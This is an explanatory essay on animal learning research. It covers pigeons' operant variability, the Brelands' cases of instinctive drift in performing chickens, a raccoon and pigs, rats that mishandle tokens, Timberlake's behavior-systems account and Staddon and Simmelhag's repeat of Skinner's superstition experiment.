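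In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer blamed the requirement of four pecks on each key. Only 70 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of eight pecks meet it, so a bird that pecked at random would fail nearly three times in four, however much it varied. Without the requirement, their pigeons earned food on more than 90 percent of trials. But Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, point out that the birds in these comparisons varied at least about as much with the requirement as without it, so the requirement explained why they lost food but not why they failed to vary.

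Page and Neuringer then required more variation. Under a *lag 5* rule, a sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the previous five. A repetition led to a short timeout in the dark. When they raised the lag from 5 to 25, the birds produced a larger share of different sequences, but at lag 50 the share fell slightly.

A bird could in principle satisfy lag 50 by rotating through 51 sequences in a fixed order, but it would have to keep track of more than 400 pecks. Random pecking is far easier and works nearly as well. If all 256 sequences are equally likely, the chance that a new one differs from each of the last *n* is

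(255/256)^*n*,

which is 98 percent for a lag of 5, 91 percent for 25 and 82 percent for 50. Neuringer came to believe that animals have some internal source of random behavior that reinforcement can turn up or down.

The birds did not get food on every trial, however, so extinction could still have caused the variation. Neuringer and Jensen (2012), in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, describe how Page and Neuringer tested this. In one condition, pigeons worked under the lag 50 rule while a computer recorded which trials ended in food and which in a timeout. In the other, called the *yoked* condition, the computer replayed the same series of outcomes to the same bird, whatever it pecked. The amount and timing of the food were the same, but the bird no longer had to vary its pecking to get it. The pigeons varied significantly more under the lag rule, and later experiments have confirmed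 this many times.

The yoked comparison shows that making food depend on varied behavior itself increases variation, and that infrequent or irregular food is not the main cause.

### Later criticism

Nergaard and Holth accept the result but dispute what it shows. A yoked pigeon can peck the same sequence on every trial and still get its usual share of food, so no sequence undergoes extinction. Under lag 50, a sequence that has just earned food cannot earn any more for the next 50 trials, while rare sequences can. The yoked condition therefore matches the overall rate of food but not the extinction of repeated sequences, which the alternative explanation relies on.

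Holth tried to make this process visible by giving rats a few distinct acts in place of long sequences of pecks. A rat could press any of three levers or poke its nose into a hole, and each act produced water only if the rat had done all three others since it last did that one. The rats learned to cycle through the four acts and earned water almost every time. In the fifty-seventh session, Holth hung a chain from the ceiling as a fifth option. One rat pulled it almost at once and got water. That reward made the rat repeat the new act rather than look for another new one. It pulled the chain again and again without reward, more and more slowly, until it had done the other four acts and the chain produced water again. Sixteen sessions later, the rat mixed all five acts fairly irregularly.

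Machado found that pigeons varied their pecking even when they didn't have to. He gave food for eight-peck sequences with a certain number of switches between the keys. The birds could have repeated one such sequence every time, but they produced many different ones. Reinforcement of switching explains some of the variation but not all of it, because pigeons eventually varied more under a lag 25 rule, which required each sequence to differ from the previous 25.

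Nergaard and Holth also list ways in which variation behaves unlike other operants. Delaying the food disrupts a learned repetition but usually leaves variation unchanged, and alcohol has a similar effect. Forced pauses between pecks increase variation. In an experiment by Morris, pigeons had to make four-peck sequences that differed from the previous two. They succeeded on fewer than 32 percent of trials when they could peck freely, but on about 75 percent when the lights went out for two seconds after each peck. Random pecking would have succeeded on 88 percent. Most of these findings don't show whether variation comes from an internal random process or from the breakdown of repetition, because in either case anything that makes a sequence hard to remember should interfere with repeating it.

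One finding favors the critics. When rats or pigeons had to produce four acceptable sequences for each reward, they varied more in the first two than in the last two. Animals normally meet a requirement better as food gets closer, but these animals became more repetitive, which the rule penalized.

Two other results are harder for the critics to explain. Page and Neuringer's birds earned food on every trial in some lag 5 sessions, so those sessions contained no extinction. Nergaard and Holth reply that pigeons under lenient rules can settle into a fixed rotation, and that extinction may have had its effect earlier. That may be right, but it explains how variation begins better than how it lasts. The second result is that colored lights can control variation. Pigeons learned to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary when they were red, and they switched when the experimenters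 exchanged the colors. In a related experiment, Denney and Neuringer found that rats' behavior differed most between the "vary" signal and a yoked signal immediately after the signal changed, when extinction had had little time to act. Animals can evidently learn when variation is rewarded, even if extinction is what first makes them vary.

Even in Neuringer's view, reinforcement mostly spreads behavior across the acts that can earn food. His pigeons produced two familiar pecks in new orders. Budgerigars did slightly more when Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland fed them only for calls that differed from up to three preceding calls. Most modified and recombined calls they already had, but one met the requirement by pecking the chamber wall.

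### Old acts in new combinations

When an act stops earning rewards, animals often return to one that was rewarded in the past, which psychologists call *resurgence*. In the usual test, an animal learns act A, then gets rewards only for act B until it stops doing A. When B is no longer rewarded either, A returns, although it has not been rewarded in the meantime. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, counts the porpoise study among the examples, and Hou's flips on the sixteenth day did come mixed with earlier acts. Those acts could not satisfy the rule because they were not new, but they gave Hou more to combine, possibly into something new.

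Epstein built such combinations deliberately. In 1984, he and three colleagues taught pigeons to push a box toward a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. They then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere in the chamber. The birds pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. Pigeons failed if they had learned to climb and peck but not to push the box toward a target. In the 1987 experiment, the box was behind a door, and a pigeon that had also learned to open doors combined all four acts.

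Epstein explains this without appealing to a special faculty of insight. Reaching for the banana fails and weakens, and pushing, which was rewarded before, resurges. Pushing happens to bring the box under the banana, which is already a signal to climb. He later expressed the idea in equations that update the probability of each act from moment to moment. In *On the Orderliness of Behavioral Variability*, Epstein (2014) reports that a computer model based on these equations has been useful in predicting fairly complex behavior in the laboratory.

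The pigeon had never performed the whole sequence, so no reward could have selected it beforehand. But Epstein knew the solution and had taught the bird every part of it. The other birds' failures show how much the pigeon's success depended on that training, and the same question arises when a language model has to combine steps it has learned separately. By contrast, nobody had taught Malia to draw in the silt, and no record shows which earlier movements, if any, she combined to do it.

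## Performing chickens, raccoons and pigs that drifted back to instinct

Epstein's pigeons combined separately learned acts into a new performance. In some commercially trained animals, by contrast, an established performance deteriorated even though it still earned food. Breland and Breland (1961) described five such cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* and introduced the term "instinctive drift".

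Keller Breland was the colleague who had given up research after the bowling pigeon. His wife, Marian, had also studied under Skinner. In 1947 the couple founded Animal Behavior Enterprises, which supplied performing animals for advertisements, fairs, museums and television. Keller was still a personnel manager at the time, according to Time's *I.Q. Zoo*. In 1955 they opened the IQ Zoo in Hot Springs, Arkansas, where, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *A Brief History*, chickens walked tightropes and raccoons played basketball.

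The Brelands' first report, in 1951, was wholly optimistic because Skinner's methods had worked for them outside the laboratory. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer and whales. They had also run into a series of failures, and they wrote that nothing in their background had prepared them for these.

### Chickens that scratched, grabbed and chased

The Brelands wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to earn food. The chickens stayed on the platform, but more than half also scratched at it, as chickens do when looking for food on the ground. The longer they had to wait, the more persistently they scratched. About another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots.

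The Brelands then changed the exhibit to suit the chickens. A bantam came out of a compartment, walked about three feet and pulled a rubber loop, which started a four-note tune. It then stepped onto a slightly raised disc and scratched round and round, about twice a second, until the feeder worked 15 seconds later. To the audience, the chicken appeared to turn on a jukebox and dance. It only had to stand on the disc to be fed, but it might scratch more than 10,000 times in a three-hour working day. The scratching took effort, but it kept the bird on the disc, so the bird lost no food.

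A second exhibit sold small toys in plastic capsules. When a light came on, a chicken pulled a loop that released a capsule onto a 16-inch slide. The capsule rolled down and stopped near the end, where one or two straight pecks knocked it off to the customer. A feeder then gave the chicken food. Most chickens learned this quickly, but a good 20 percent failed. After knocking off a few capsules correctly, they began to grab them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. They got no food for this, yet some dragged in more than half of their capsules.

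The chickens rarely began grabbing the capsules before the capsules started to roll. At first the trainer placed a capsule on the slide by hand, and the chicken reliably pecked it off. The trainer then added the light and the loop, and the capsules came rolling toward the chicken. The Brelands write that "most chickens" started to grab at this stage, which fits a failure rate of 20 percent only if many grabbed too seldom to fail. The trainer introduced the light and the loop at about the same time as the movement, so the movement may not have been the only cause.

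Movement also mattered in the baseball exhibit. A chicken in a four-foot cage reached through an opening and pulled a loop that swung a miniature bat. If it pulled hard enough, the bat hit a small ball up a playing field. When the ball got past the toy players to the back fence, a feeder sounded at the other end of the cage, and the chicken ran there to eat. If the ball stopped short, the chicken tried again. Chickens did this well until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. As soon as the ball moved, the birds became wildly excited, jumped onto the field and chased it, pecking it in all directions and sometimes onto the floor. Chasing the ball never earned food, but the chickens kept doing it so persistently that the Brelands had to put the cage back.

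These chickens chased the ball as soon as the cage was gone. They had never been able to reach it before, so the chasing did not gradually replace a trained act. The cage may have blocked a tendency they already had.

### Coins that a raccoon and several pigs would not let go

For another display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank. The animal was tame and eager, and it easily learned to pick up a coin for food. The Brelands then gave it a five-inch metal box and required it to drop the coin inside. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up the display.

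The raccoon had trouble as soon as the trainers introduced the box, so it never fully mastered the performance. This was partly a failure of shaping, because the trainers could get the raccoon to put each coin into the box but not to let go of it promptly.

The pigs, by contrast, began very well. They had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, and usually got food after every four or five coins. The Brelands had shaped this behavior by starting with a single coin close to the bank. At first a pig ran eagerly to the bank with each coin and hurried back for the next. Over the following weeks it slowed down. It still ran to pick up each coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, pick it up, toss it in the air and drop it again. Pigs look for food in soil by pushing and digging with their snouts, which is called *rooting*.

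The Brelands first suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, but when they made it much hungrier, the rooting grew stronger. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet. At one reward every ten minutes, it no longer earned enough food for the day. The same problem developed in one pig after another, usually after weeks or months of good work.

Keller Breland nevertheless thought highly of pigs. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *smart swine*, he often said that few animals were as talented at making delicate movements with their lips.

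### What the Brelands meant by instinctive drift

The Brelands thought that all five cases followed one pattern, which they summarized as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". An animal with a strong instinctive behavior close to the trained response will drift toward the instinctive behavior as it goes on performing. This harms the trained behavior and may even delay or prevent the reward.

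In each case the Brelands recognized an act that the species uses to get food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat, and pounding would break open a seed pod or kill an insect. A raccoon may rub the shell off a crayfish the way it rubbed the coins. They called such acts "instinctive" because they considered the more respectable term "species-specific" misleading, since several species may share an instinct.

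The theory Keller and Marian Breland had learned led them to expect different behavior on nearly every point. Practice with reward should strengthen an act, but the pigs' performance got worse over weeks. Thorndike's cats gradually dropped the movements that did not open the door, whereas the raccoon rubbed its coins more and more. Under the "law of least effort", an animal should settle on the easiest way to a reward, but rooting a coin along takes more work than carrying it. The extra behavior also delayed the food by minutes, though the contingency required no delay.

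These behaviors were unrewarded in different senses, however. The pigs and the raccoon usually got their coins into the container eventually, so food did follow the rooting and rubbing. That delayed food could have reinforced those acts to some extent, but a theory of reinforcement would still have to explain why the animals increasingly did them instead of carrying the coins directly, which brought the same food much sooner. A chicken that dragged a capsule into its cage got no food for that capsule, so its behavior is much harder to explain by delayed reward.

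The effect of hunger is easier to understand if rooting is part of how a pig looks for food, because hunger would then strengthen both rooting and carrying, and could strengthen rooting more. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) later took a similar approach, treating instinctive drift as one of several anomalies better explained by competition among an animal's tendencies to act than by further "laws of learning". In the Brelands' cases, carrying the coin would compete with treating it as food.

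### Three hidden assumptions

The Brelands blamed the failures on behaviorists' unstated assumptions that an animal comes to the laboratory as virtually a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be conditioned to any stimulus about equally well.

The coin exhibits are evidence against all three assumptions the Brelands questioned: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that species differences are insignificant, and that all responses can be conditioned about equally well to all stimuli. The pigs and the raccoon had much the same task, putting coins into a container for food, but the pigs rooted the coins and the raccoon rubbed them. The trainers had taught neither behavior. The Brelands also briefly mention other failures that bear on the last assumption. They found it very difficult to condition vocal sounds with food in many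 species, and they had trouble teaching a cow to kick, though cows can kick.

Skinner denied that anyone held such views. In a passage from *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he repeated the three assumptions and wrote that "no reputable student of animal behavior" had ever taken that position. The evidence is mixed. Bob Bailey, an animal trainer who became the company's general manager and married Marian after Keller's death, points out in *Animal Training* that a 1966 text by Teitelbaum called the stimulus, the response and the reinforcement "completely arbitrary and interchangeable". Teitelbaum's statement, written five years after the Brelands' paper, comes very close to the third assumption.

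*Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* (Verplanck, 1955) argued six years before the Brelands that learning works within limits set by an animal's genes. Verplanck was a Harvard psychologist who saw his work as part of the study of learning. He warned that results from rats might not apply even to guinea pigs, in which hunger affects feeding so differently that the usual relation between hunger and lever pressing almost disappears. The Brelands had a similar problem with hoofed animals, which did not work appreciably harder when they were hungrier.

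Verplanck also described 20 rats that had food pellets in their cages for only an hour a day. On the second day, when the experimenter reached in to remove the leftovers, one rat seized a pellet and carried it to the back of the cage. By the end of the week all 20 were doing this, and some took several pellets. Verplanck complained that psychologists learned to ignore or prevent such behavior.

His complaint helps explain how Skinner and the Brelands could disagree about what psychologists believed. The Brelands were describing research habits that few people would have defended as a theory. Skinner acknowledged that experimenters choose stimuli, responses and rewards that suit the species, and that a pigeon normally pecks a disk rather than flipping a switch. This choice shows that experimenters knew responses were not all alike, but it also kept the difficult combinations out of their results.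 The uniform results could then suggest that species mattered little. Bailey and Marian Breland Bailey (1993) took a middle position in a later comment, *Misbehavior*. They wrote that many supporters of behavior analysis, the school that grew out of Skinner's work, had failed to see how much species differences mattered.

### How strong the evidence is

Few laboratories could match the Brelands' experience. They had worked with thousands of animals for 14 years, often with the same animal for months, long enough to see its performance slowly decline. They also had a commercial reason to notice when an act went wrong and try to fix it.

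The Brelands' paper is thin evidence for a general law, though. They chose the five examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures, so the examples show what failure looked like but not how often it happened among the 6,000 animals. The paper gives the proportions of chickens that scratched or failed with the capsules, but few other counts. It does not give the number of pigs or how fast they worked before the decline. The Brelands also mention hamsters that stopped working after four or five rewards, cats that would not leave the feeder and porpoises that swallowed the balls they were supposed to handle. The porpoises fit the definition of drift fairly well, but the hamsters just stopped working, which has many possible causes.

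The study had no control groups. The most important gap, as Skinner pointed out, was that the Brelands used only food as a reward, so they could not be sure that food brought out the feeding behavior. A pig that carried coins for water, or for a chance to run, might have rooted less or not at all. Skinner still thought their interpretation was plausible. The Brelands could also have varied the object, since a pig may treat a wooden coin as food more readily than something it cannot easily push or toss. Experimenters later made controlled comparisons with rats.

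The word "instinctive" is another weakness, because the Brelands identified instincts by their resemblance to what the species does in nature. Verplanck had argued that the only defensible criterion is whether an animal performs the act at its first opportunity, with no earlier chance to learn it, and that this is nearly impossible to establish. The paper does not describe the animals' upbringing. A pig that had rooted successfully for food since it was young would have a strong habit as well as an inherited tendency, and the exhibit could not separate their effects.

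An older habit would not explain the decline by itself. The decline was not ordinary resurgence, because carrying coins still earned the pigs food. A pig had to bring four or five coins to earn a reward, so most deposits went unrewarded, and withholding rewards makes behavior more variable. That might explain some loss of neatness, but not why pig after pig turned to the same act.

### Most of the training worked

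The failures occurred at a successful business. Four out of five chickens learned to deliver the capsules. According to Bailey, the company had trained more than 15,000 animals of over 140 species by 1984. His trainers often worked with a dozen chickens at once. Over ten years, the company's research halved the time needed to train a dancing chicken.

This success came partly from choosing familiar acts. The University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences* explains that the IQ Zoo's animals seldom did anything new to them. Ducks dabble for food with their bills, so a duck that dabbled at a guitar's strings seemed to play it. Scratching and dabbling have a high operant level, meaning that the animals do them often without training, so they are easy to reinforce, and drifting toward them improves the show.

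The capsule chickens had the opposite problem. Pecking a small object is natural for a chicken and therefore easy to train, but it goes with other feeding behaviors that the exhibit could not use. Resemblance to natural behavior helps when a trainer wants the whole natural act, but can cause trouble when the trainer wants only its first step.

Not every animal had trouble with coins. Cook-Hasley and Wiebers describe a rabbit that Marian trained in 1954 to drop coins into a model bank for a television commercial. Rabbits do not root like pigs or handle food like raccoons, so the coins may have been less likely to set off a competing act. The commercial ran for about twenty years, but it was filmed, so the rabbit had to succeed only while the camera was running. The pigs also performed perfectly for weeks before they drifted, so the rabbit's success does not show that its training would have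 lasted.

### The replies

The Brelands conceded that the dancing chicken might be an example of what Skinner called "superstition", in which food that arrives by coincidence strengthens whatever the animal was just doing. A chicken that happens to be scratching when the feeder works may scratch more the next time. Coincidence could explain why over half of the birds settled on scratching, because hungry chickens scratch a great deal and food would often have arrived while they were doing it. Later experiments with pigeons examined this explanation, along with one based on Pavlovian conditioning. Coincidence is a much less convincing explanation for why chickens dragged capsules into the cage, because doing so took away the chance of food.

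Skinner replied that the cases were plausible and "not disturbing". He distinguished the contingencies of an animal's lifetime from those under which its species evolved. Both shape behavior, and when they favor different acts, either may prevail. As an example of training that overrode instinct, he described a hungry pigeon from the missile project that had learned to peck very rapidly at a target. It began to peck at its food just as fast, too fast to take the grain into its mouth, and started to starve.

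This is a fair objection to the Brelands' claim that instinctive behavior is generally stronger than conditioned behavior. However, a single bird is no better controlled as evidence than the pigs. Pecking is also part of how pigeons feed, so the example shows training distorting a natural act more than an artificial act overriding one. Skinner's account also does not predict whether instinct or conditioning will prevail in a new case. With the Brelands' rule, a trainer can at least expect trouble after long practice in tasks that resemble the way the animal gets its food.

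The wording of the 1961 paper sharpened the dispute. The Brelands called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", though they also praised conditioning techniques and placed the weakness in the philosophy behind them. Many behavior analysts concluded that the Brelands had deserted them. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey said that this was a misunderstanding, and that Keller's outspokenness had probably contributed to it. She said they had never meant to abandon operant conditioning or behavior analysis, only to persuade people to look at other animals and see what they did. By her account, Skinner also took the paper as a rejection at first, but they made up with him.

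## Laboratory rats that kept hold of their tokens

In the 1930s, Skinner trained a rat named Pliny to drop a marble into a raised tube, but Pliny did not always let go of it. *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (Timberlake, 2001) reports that the rat kept mouthing the marble and pulling it back as it disappeared into the hole. Skinner put a chimney around the hole to stop this. William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, had heard about it from Skinner in 1975.

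Timberlake thinks misbehavior is "more the rule than the exception" when someone first trains a new act or a new species, and that most experimenters respond as Skinner did, by changing the equipment until the trouble goes away. They then publish the behavior that remains. When he built levers from scratch, rats nosed under them, chewed them, and tugged and shook them, although rats in films of standard equipment press neatly. From the late 1970s, a few psychologists instead gave rats a token task that produced misbehavior and measured it.

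### Ball bearings for food and for water

Boakes, Poli, Lockwood and Goodall reported four such experiments in 1978, in which rats had to drop ball bearings into a hole to earn food or water. Burgos (2015) reports in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* that the rats, like the Brelands' raccoon, kept doing other things with the ball, such as chewing it. This delayed the reward, which came only after the ball had dropped. The experimenters timed the deliveries, which gave them a measure of misbehavior that the Brelands had lacked.

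They could now change one part of the task at a time, including the reward, which Skinner had criticized the Brelands for never varying. The kind of reward had only a moderate effect, with rats working for water delivering the balls faster than rats working for food. Rats also took longer to deliver nylon balls than steel ones.

Boakes and colleagues proposed that the rats learned two things at once. They learned the operant contingency, in which dropping the ball produces food. They also saw and felt a ball before every delivery of food, so the ball came to predict food, as Pavlov's tone did for his dogs. The ball then evoked feeding behavior, and a rat can't drop a ball while chewing it. This would explain why the Brelands' pigs worked well for weeks before they got worse. A token becomes a reliable signal for food only after the animal has earned food with it many times, so successful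 training would build up the behavior that later disrupts the trained response.

The simplest version of this idea is *stimulus substitution*, in which an animal responds to a signal as it would to the reward itself. A rat should therefore chew a ball that predicts food and lick one that predicts water. Boakes and colleagues warned that their results did not fit this version very well, because they thought it predicted a larger difference between food and water than they had found. It also doesn't explain why deliveries were slower with nylon, since a nylon ball and a steel ball that predict the same food should be equally good substitutes. A rat's teeth can grip nylon more easily than steel, which may be the reason, but then the rat's behavior depends on the ball's properties as well as on the food.

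### A computer in place of the trainer

Another possible cause is accidental reinforcement. A person who shapes a rat to deposit balls has to reward it for approaching, touching and picking up a ball, and the rat may well be chewing the ball when the food arrives. In 1989 Midgley, Lea and Kirby had a computer, rather than a person, decide which acts leading up to the deposit to reward.

The rats still chewed and handled the balls, although this reduced the food they earned. A trainer's careless timing therefore cannot be the general cause. Coincidence can still contribute, because a rat has to hold a ball before dropping it, and food arrives soon afterward. But a rat that needs five seconds to carry a ball to the hole and spends another ten chewing it would make only a third as many deliveries in the same working time. As with the Brelands' pigs, coincidence alone does not explain why the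 slower behavior persists.

Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, rejects the idea that food strengthens whatever behavior it follows. If it did, someone who was watching television when a pizza arrived would be inclined to watch more television. He cites an experiment in which hungry rats got food every 30 seconds regardless of what they did. The rats drank and ran early in each interval but stopped before the next food came. Baum concludes that food *induces* activities, meaning that its mere occurrence in a situation makes them more frequent, and he counts the Brelands' cases among his examples.

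A defender of accidental reinforcement could reply that food weakly strengthens even acts that ended several seconds earlier. That addition makes the theory hard to test by timing alone, but it still suggests that different animals should develop different habits, depending on what each was doing when food arrived. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* points out that researchers can check this only if they systematically record many kinds of behavior, and that some studies recorded too few.

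### A ball that rolled past

In a token task, the ball always predicts food and the rat always has to handle it. In 1982 Timberlake and two of his undergraduate students, Glenda Wahl and Deborah King, separated these two features. In their first experiment, a ball bearing rolled through the chamber and food followed, but the rat did not have to touch it. In two later experiments, the rat got food only if it touched the ball. Burgos reports that the rats treated the ball much the same way in both cases. Those that had to touch it also nosed, pawed, gnawed and carried it, and this extra handling delayed their food.

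The requirement to touch the ball therefore did not cause the rats to handle it. Accidental reinforcement is harder to exclude, since a rat that happened to seize the ball would have eaten soon afterward. But the rats' behavior was more organized than accidental reinforcement would suggest. Timberlake and Washburne (1989), in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*, write that laboratory rats that had never met live prey chased the rolling bearing, seized it, carried it off, bit it and turned it in their forepaws, as rats do with insects.

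Timberlake and Washburne also cite an experiment by Timberlake and Melcer in which previous poisoning stopped rats from eating but not from making predatory responses to the ball bearing. This result is hard to explain by stimulus substitution. If rats attack the bearing because it stands in for food, rats that have stopped eating should also lose interest in the bearing.

### Food brings out a whole set of acts

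Timberlake's own explanation combined the Brelands' idea of instinct with Pavlovian learning. Arnet, in *William Timberlake*, traces it partly to ethology, the study of animals' natural behavior. Ethologists thought of an animal as a hierarchy of connected activities. In Timberlake's *behavior-systems* account, a rat has a feeding system, which includes ways of searching for, catching, handling and eating food. Each of these makes the rat sensitive to certain features of its surroundings and ready to make certain movements. Food training activates the whole system, and the objects present determine which parts appear.

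The timing of the food also matters. Timberlake divides the feeding system into four states: a general search for distant food, a focused search for nearby food, handling and eating, and a further search close to where the animal has just eaten. A small object, such as a ball, that moves shortly before food arrives resembles prey at close range, so a rat pounces on it. After catching the ball, the rat continues the feeding sequence by turning it in its paws and chewing it.

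Even lever pressing may depend on this system. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* argues that a lever is about the size of a prey animal, and that a hungry rat readily begins to manipulate one in a place where it gets fed. If so, Skinner had found a device that suits the species, though a fixed lever is much less obviously like prey than a rolling ball is.

Timberlake and an undergraduate named Douglas Grant had tested a prediction of this idea in 1975, using another live rat as the signal for food. If stimulus substitution were correct, a hungry rat should have gnawed or bitten the rat that predicted its meal. According to Arnet, the experimenters stood by, ready to intervene if this happened. Instead, the hungry rats explored and sniffed the other animal. Rats normally feed in company, and Timberlake and Grant concluded that the signal had brought out the social part of feeding.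 The reward was food, as in the ball-bearing experiments, but the signal and the behavior were both different.

### Seven rodents, a cricket and a ball

If a rolling ball sets off hunting behavior, species that hunt more should respond to it more. Timberlake and Washburne compared seven rodent species, which they ranked from most to least carnivorous using reports of wild animals' stomach contents and feeding. First they dropped a live cricket into the home cages of six adults of each species, almost none of which had seen prey before. Then they tested four other animals of each species with a ball bearing that rolled across a chamber floor in under four seconds, about once a minute, ten times a day.

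In the second experiment, the ball came without food for four days. For the next ten days, a food pellet followed every ball, whatever the animal did. For the twelve days after that, the animal had to touch the ball with its nose, mouth or paws to get the pellet. The table gives the share of crickets killed and the average share of balls touched over the last three days of each stage, with the most carnivorous species at the top.

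| Species | Killed the cricket | Touched the ball before training | Touched it when food always followed | Touched it when food required contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 20% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| California mouse | 100% | 15% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
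| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

When contact earned food, the four more carnivorous species touched between a third and three-fifths of the balls, and the other three hardly touched any. The style of contact was often characteristic of the species. California mice lunged at both the cricket and the ball with their paws spread, or struck them with both forepaws. Spiny mice ran alongside and nipped. The person who recorded behavior toward the ball did not know what each species ate or how it had treated the crickets, so expectations about diet could not have biased the scores.

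These differences persisted despite shaping. Timberlake and Washburne tried to shape two gerbils by rewarding them first for turning toward the ball, then for approaching it and finally for touching it. The gerbils came to touch the ball on 30 to 40 percent of trials. The same method did not noticeably increase contact in the cotton rats, spiny mice and grasshopper mice they tried it on. The cotton rats moved about and ate normally until the balls appeared, but rarely did either again, even over more than a month of training. Their failure to touch the ball may reflect fear more than a lack of hunting behavior. Fear does not explain the low scores of the gerbils and spiny mice, which ran around the chamber throughout and mostly ignored the ball.

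Unexpectedly, pairing the ball with food did not reliably make any of these species touch it more, although it had been enough for the rats in 1982. Instead, the animals used the ball as a signal to go and wait for the pellet. In six of the seven species, they now had their heads in the food tray while the ball was rolling on more than half of the trials. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that the balls came too close together, or were too big and heavy to pass for prey unless the animal had to touch them, but they did not test either suggestion in this study.

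In the last stage, the food stopped but the ball still appeared ten times a day. At the end of 14 days, the four more carnivorous species were still touching 35 to 53 percent of the balls, far more than before training. Touching the ball may have become partly rewarding in itself for these animals. But 140 unrewarded trials is not many, and ordinary operant behavior can also last a long time without food, as Skinner's pigeons showed.

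### How chewing gets in the way

According to Timberlake, Wahl and King, natural behavior may interfere with a trained act, help it, or have no effect on it. Scratching helped the Brelands' dancing chicken by keeping the bird on the disc. In the rats that Timberlake and his colleagues studied, handling the token interfered with the trained act, and they suggested that the feeding response inhibits the trained one.

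Burgos built these three possibilities into small computer models of a nervous system. Each network had one output for the trained act, touching a token, and another for the natural response to the reward. Under a single rule, connections throughout the network strengthened whenever the reward, or a signal predicting it, caused a sudden rise in the activity of a unit modeled on the brain's dopamine cells. The networks differed only in how the two outputs were connected. The natural response inhibited touching in the "food" network, excited it in the "water" network, and had no connection to it in the "mate" network.

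All three networks first received the reward 100 times in the setting where they would be trained. After that, the reward came only when the output for touching reached half its maximum. The natural response appeared in every network and disrupted touching most in the food network and least in the mate network. The result shows that one learning rule can strengthen a trained act and its rival at the same time, with no special process for misbehavior. It does much less to explain why food disrupts behavior more than water does, because Burgos chose the connections partly to reproduce that difference and calls his reasons for choosing them speculative.

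### Keeping the food and changing the signal

The three explanations differ most clearly when the reward stays the same and the signal for it changes.

| Explanation | Why a rat chews the ball | What should happen with a different signal for the same food |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement | It happened to be chewing shortly before food came | Each animal repeats whatever it happened to do before food |
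| Stimulus substitution | It responds to the ball as if the ball were food | The animal still tries to eat the signal |
| Behavior system | Food training makes it ready to forage, and the ball resembles prey | The animal makes whichever foraging response suits the signal |

The evidence from this test favors the behavior-systems account. Rats chased and bit a ball that predicted food but sniffed a rat that predicted food, and they took longer to part with nylon than with steel. Accidental reinforcement may well add to the chewing once it has begun, but it doesn't explain why the way several species handled a ball so closely matched the way they caught a cricket. The behavior-systems account still includes Pavlovian learning, since the ball has to predict food before most rats will treat it as prey. The data count against the narrower claim that the signal simply takes the place of the food.

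However, the account explains results better than it predicts them. Grasshopper mice were the quickest hunters of the seven species, eating their crickets within nine seconds on average, yet when contact with the ball earned food, they touched it less often than deer mice did. Timberlake and Washburne proposed that such a specialized hunter soon recognizes that a smoothly rolling ball is not prey. That is plausible, and two of the mice did touch the ball more after five days of training than after twelve. But if strong hunting instincts can lead an animal either to attack the ball or to ignore it, the theory needs a way to predict which it will do.

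## Pigeons that pecked a light and lost their food

Skinner based his case for accidental reinforcement on a 1948 experiment in which pigeons got food whatever they did. A feeder gave each hungry bird five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, and nearly every bird developed a habit of its own. Skinner attributed these habits to coincidence. He argued that each delivery strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing at the time. If the next delivery came soon enough, the bird would probably be repeating that act, which would then be strengthened further.

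Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with much closer records. Four pigeons got food either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, while an observer pressed buttons to log what each bird did and when. With practice, the birds' behavior between deliveries settled into two phases. In the first few seconds after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or sidestepped along the wall. These *interim activities* differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird began a *terminal response*, which usually continued until the food arrived. All four birds eventually had the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

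Accidental reinforcement does not explain how this pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds put their heads in the feeder opening more than they did anything else, both overall and at the moment food came. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened this behavior, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck in its first seven sessions, began in the eighth and pecked at nearly full strength from then on. Once a bird started pecking, it never switched to another terminal response, even over as many as 140 sessions.

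The terminal response also depended on how likely food was at each moment. On the varying schedule, no interval lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had gone 13 seconds without food would get none before 21 seconds. Two birds responded slightly less during this gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning circles.

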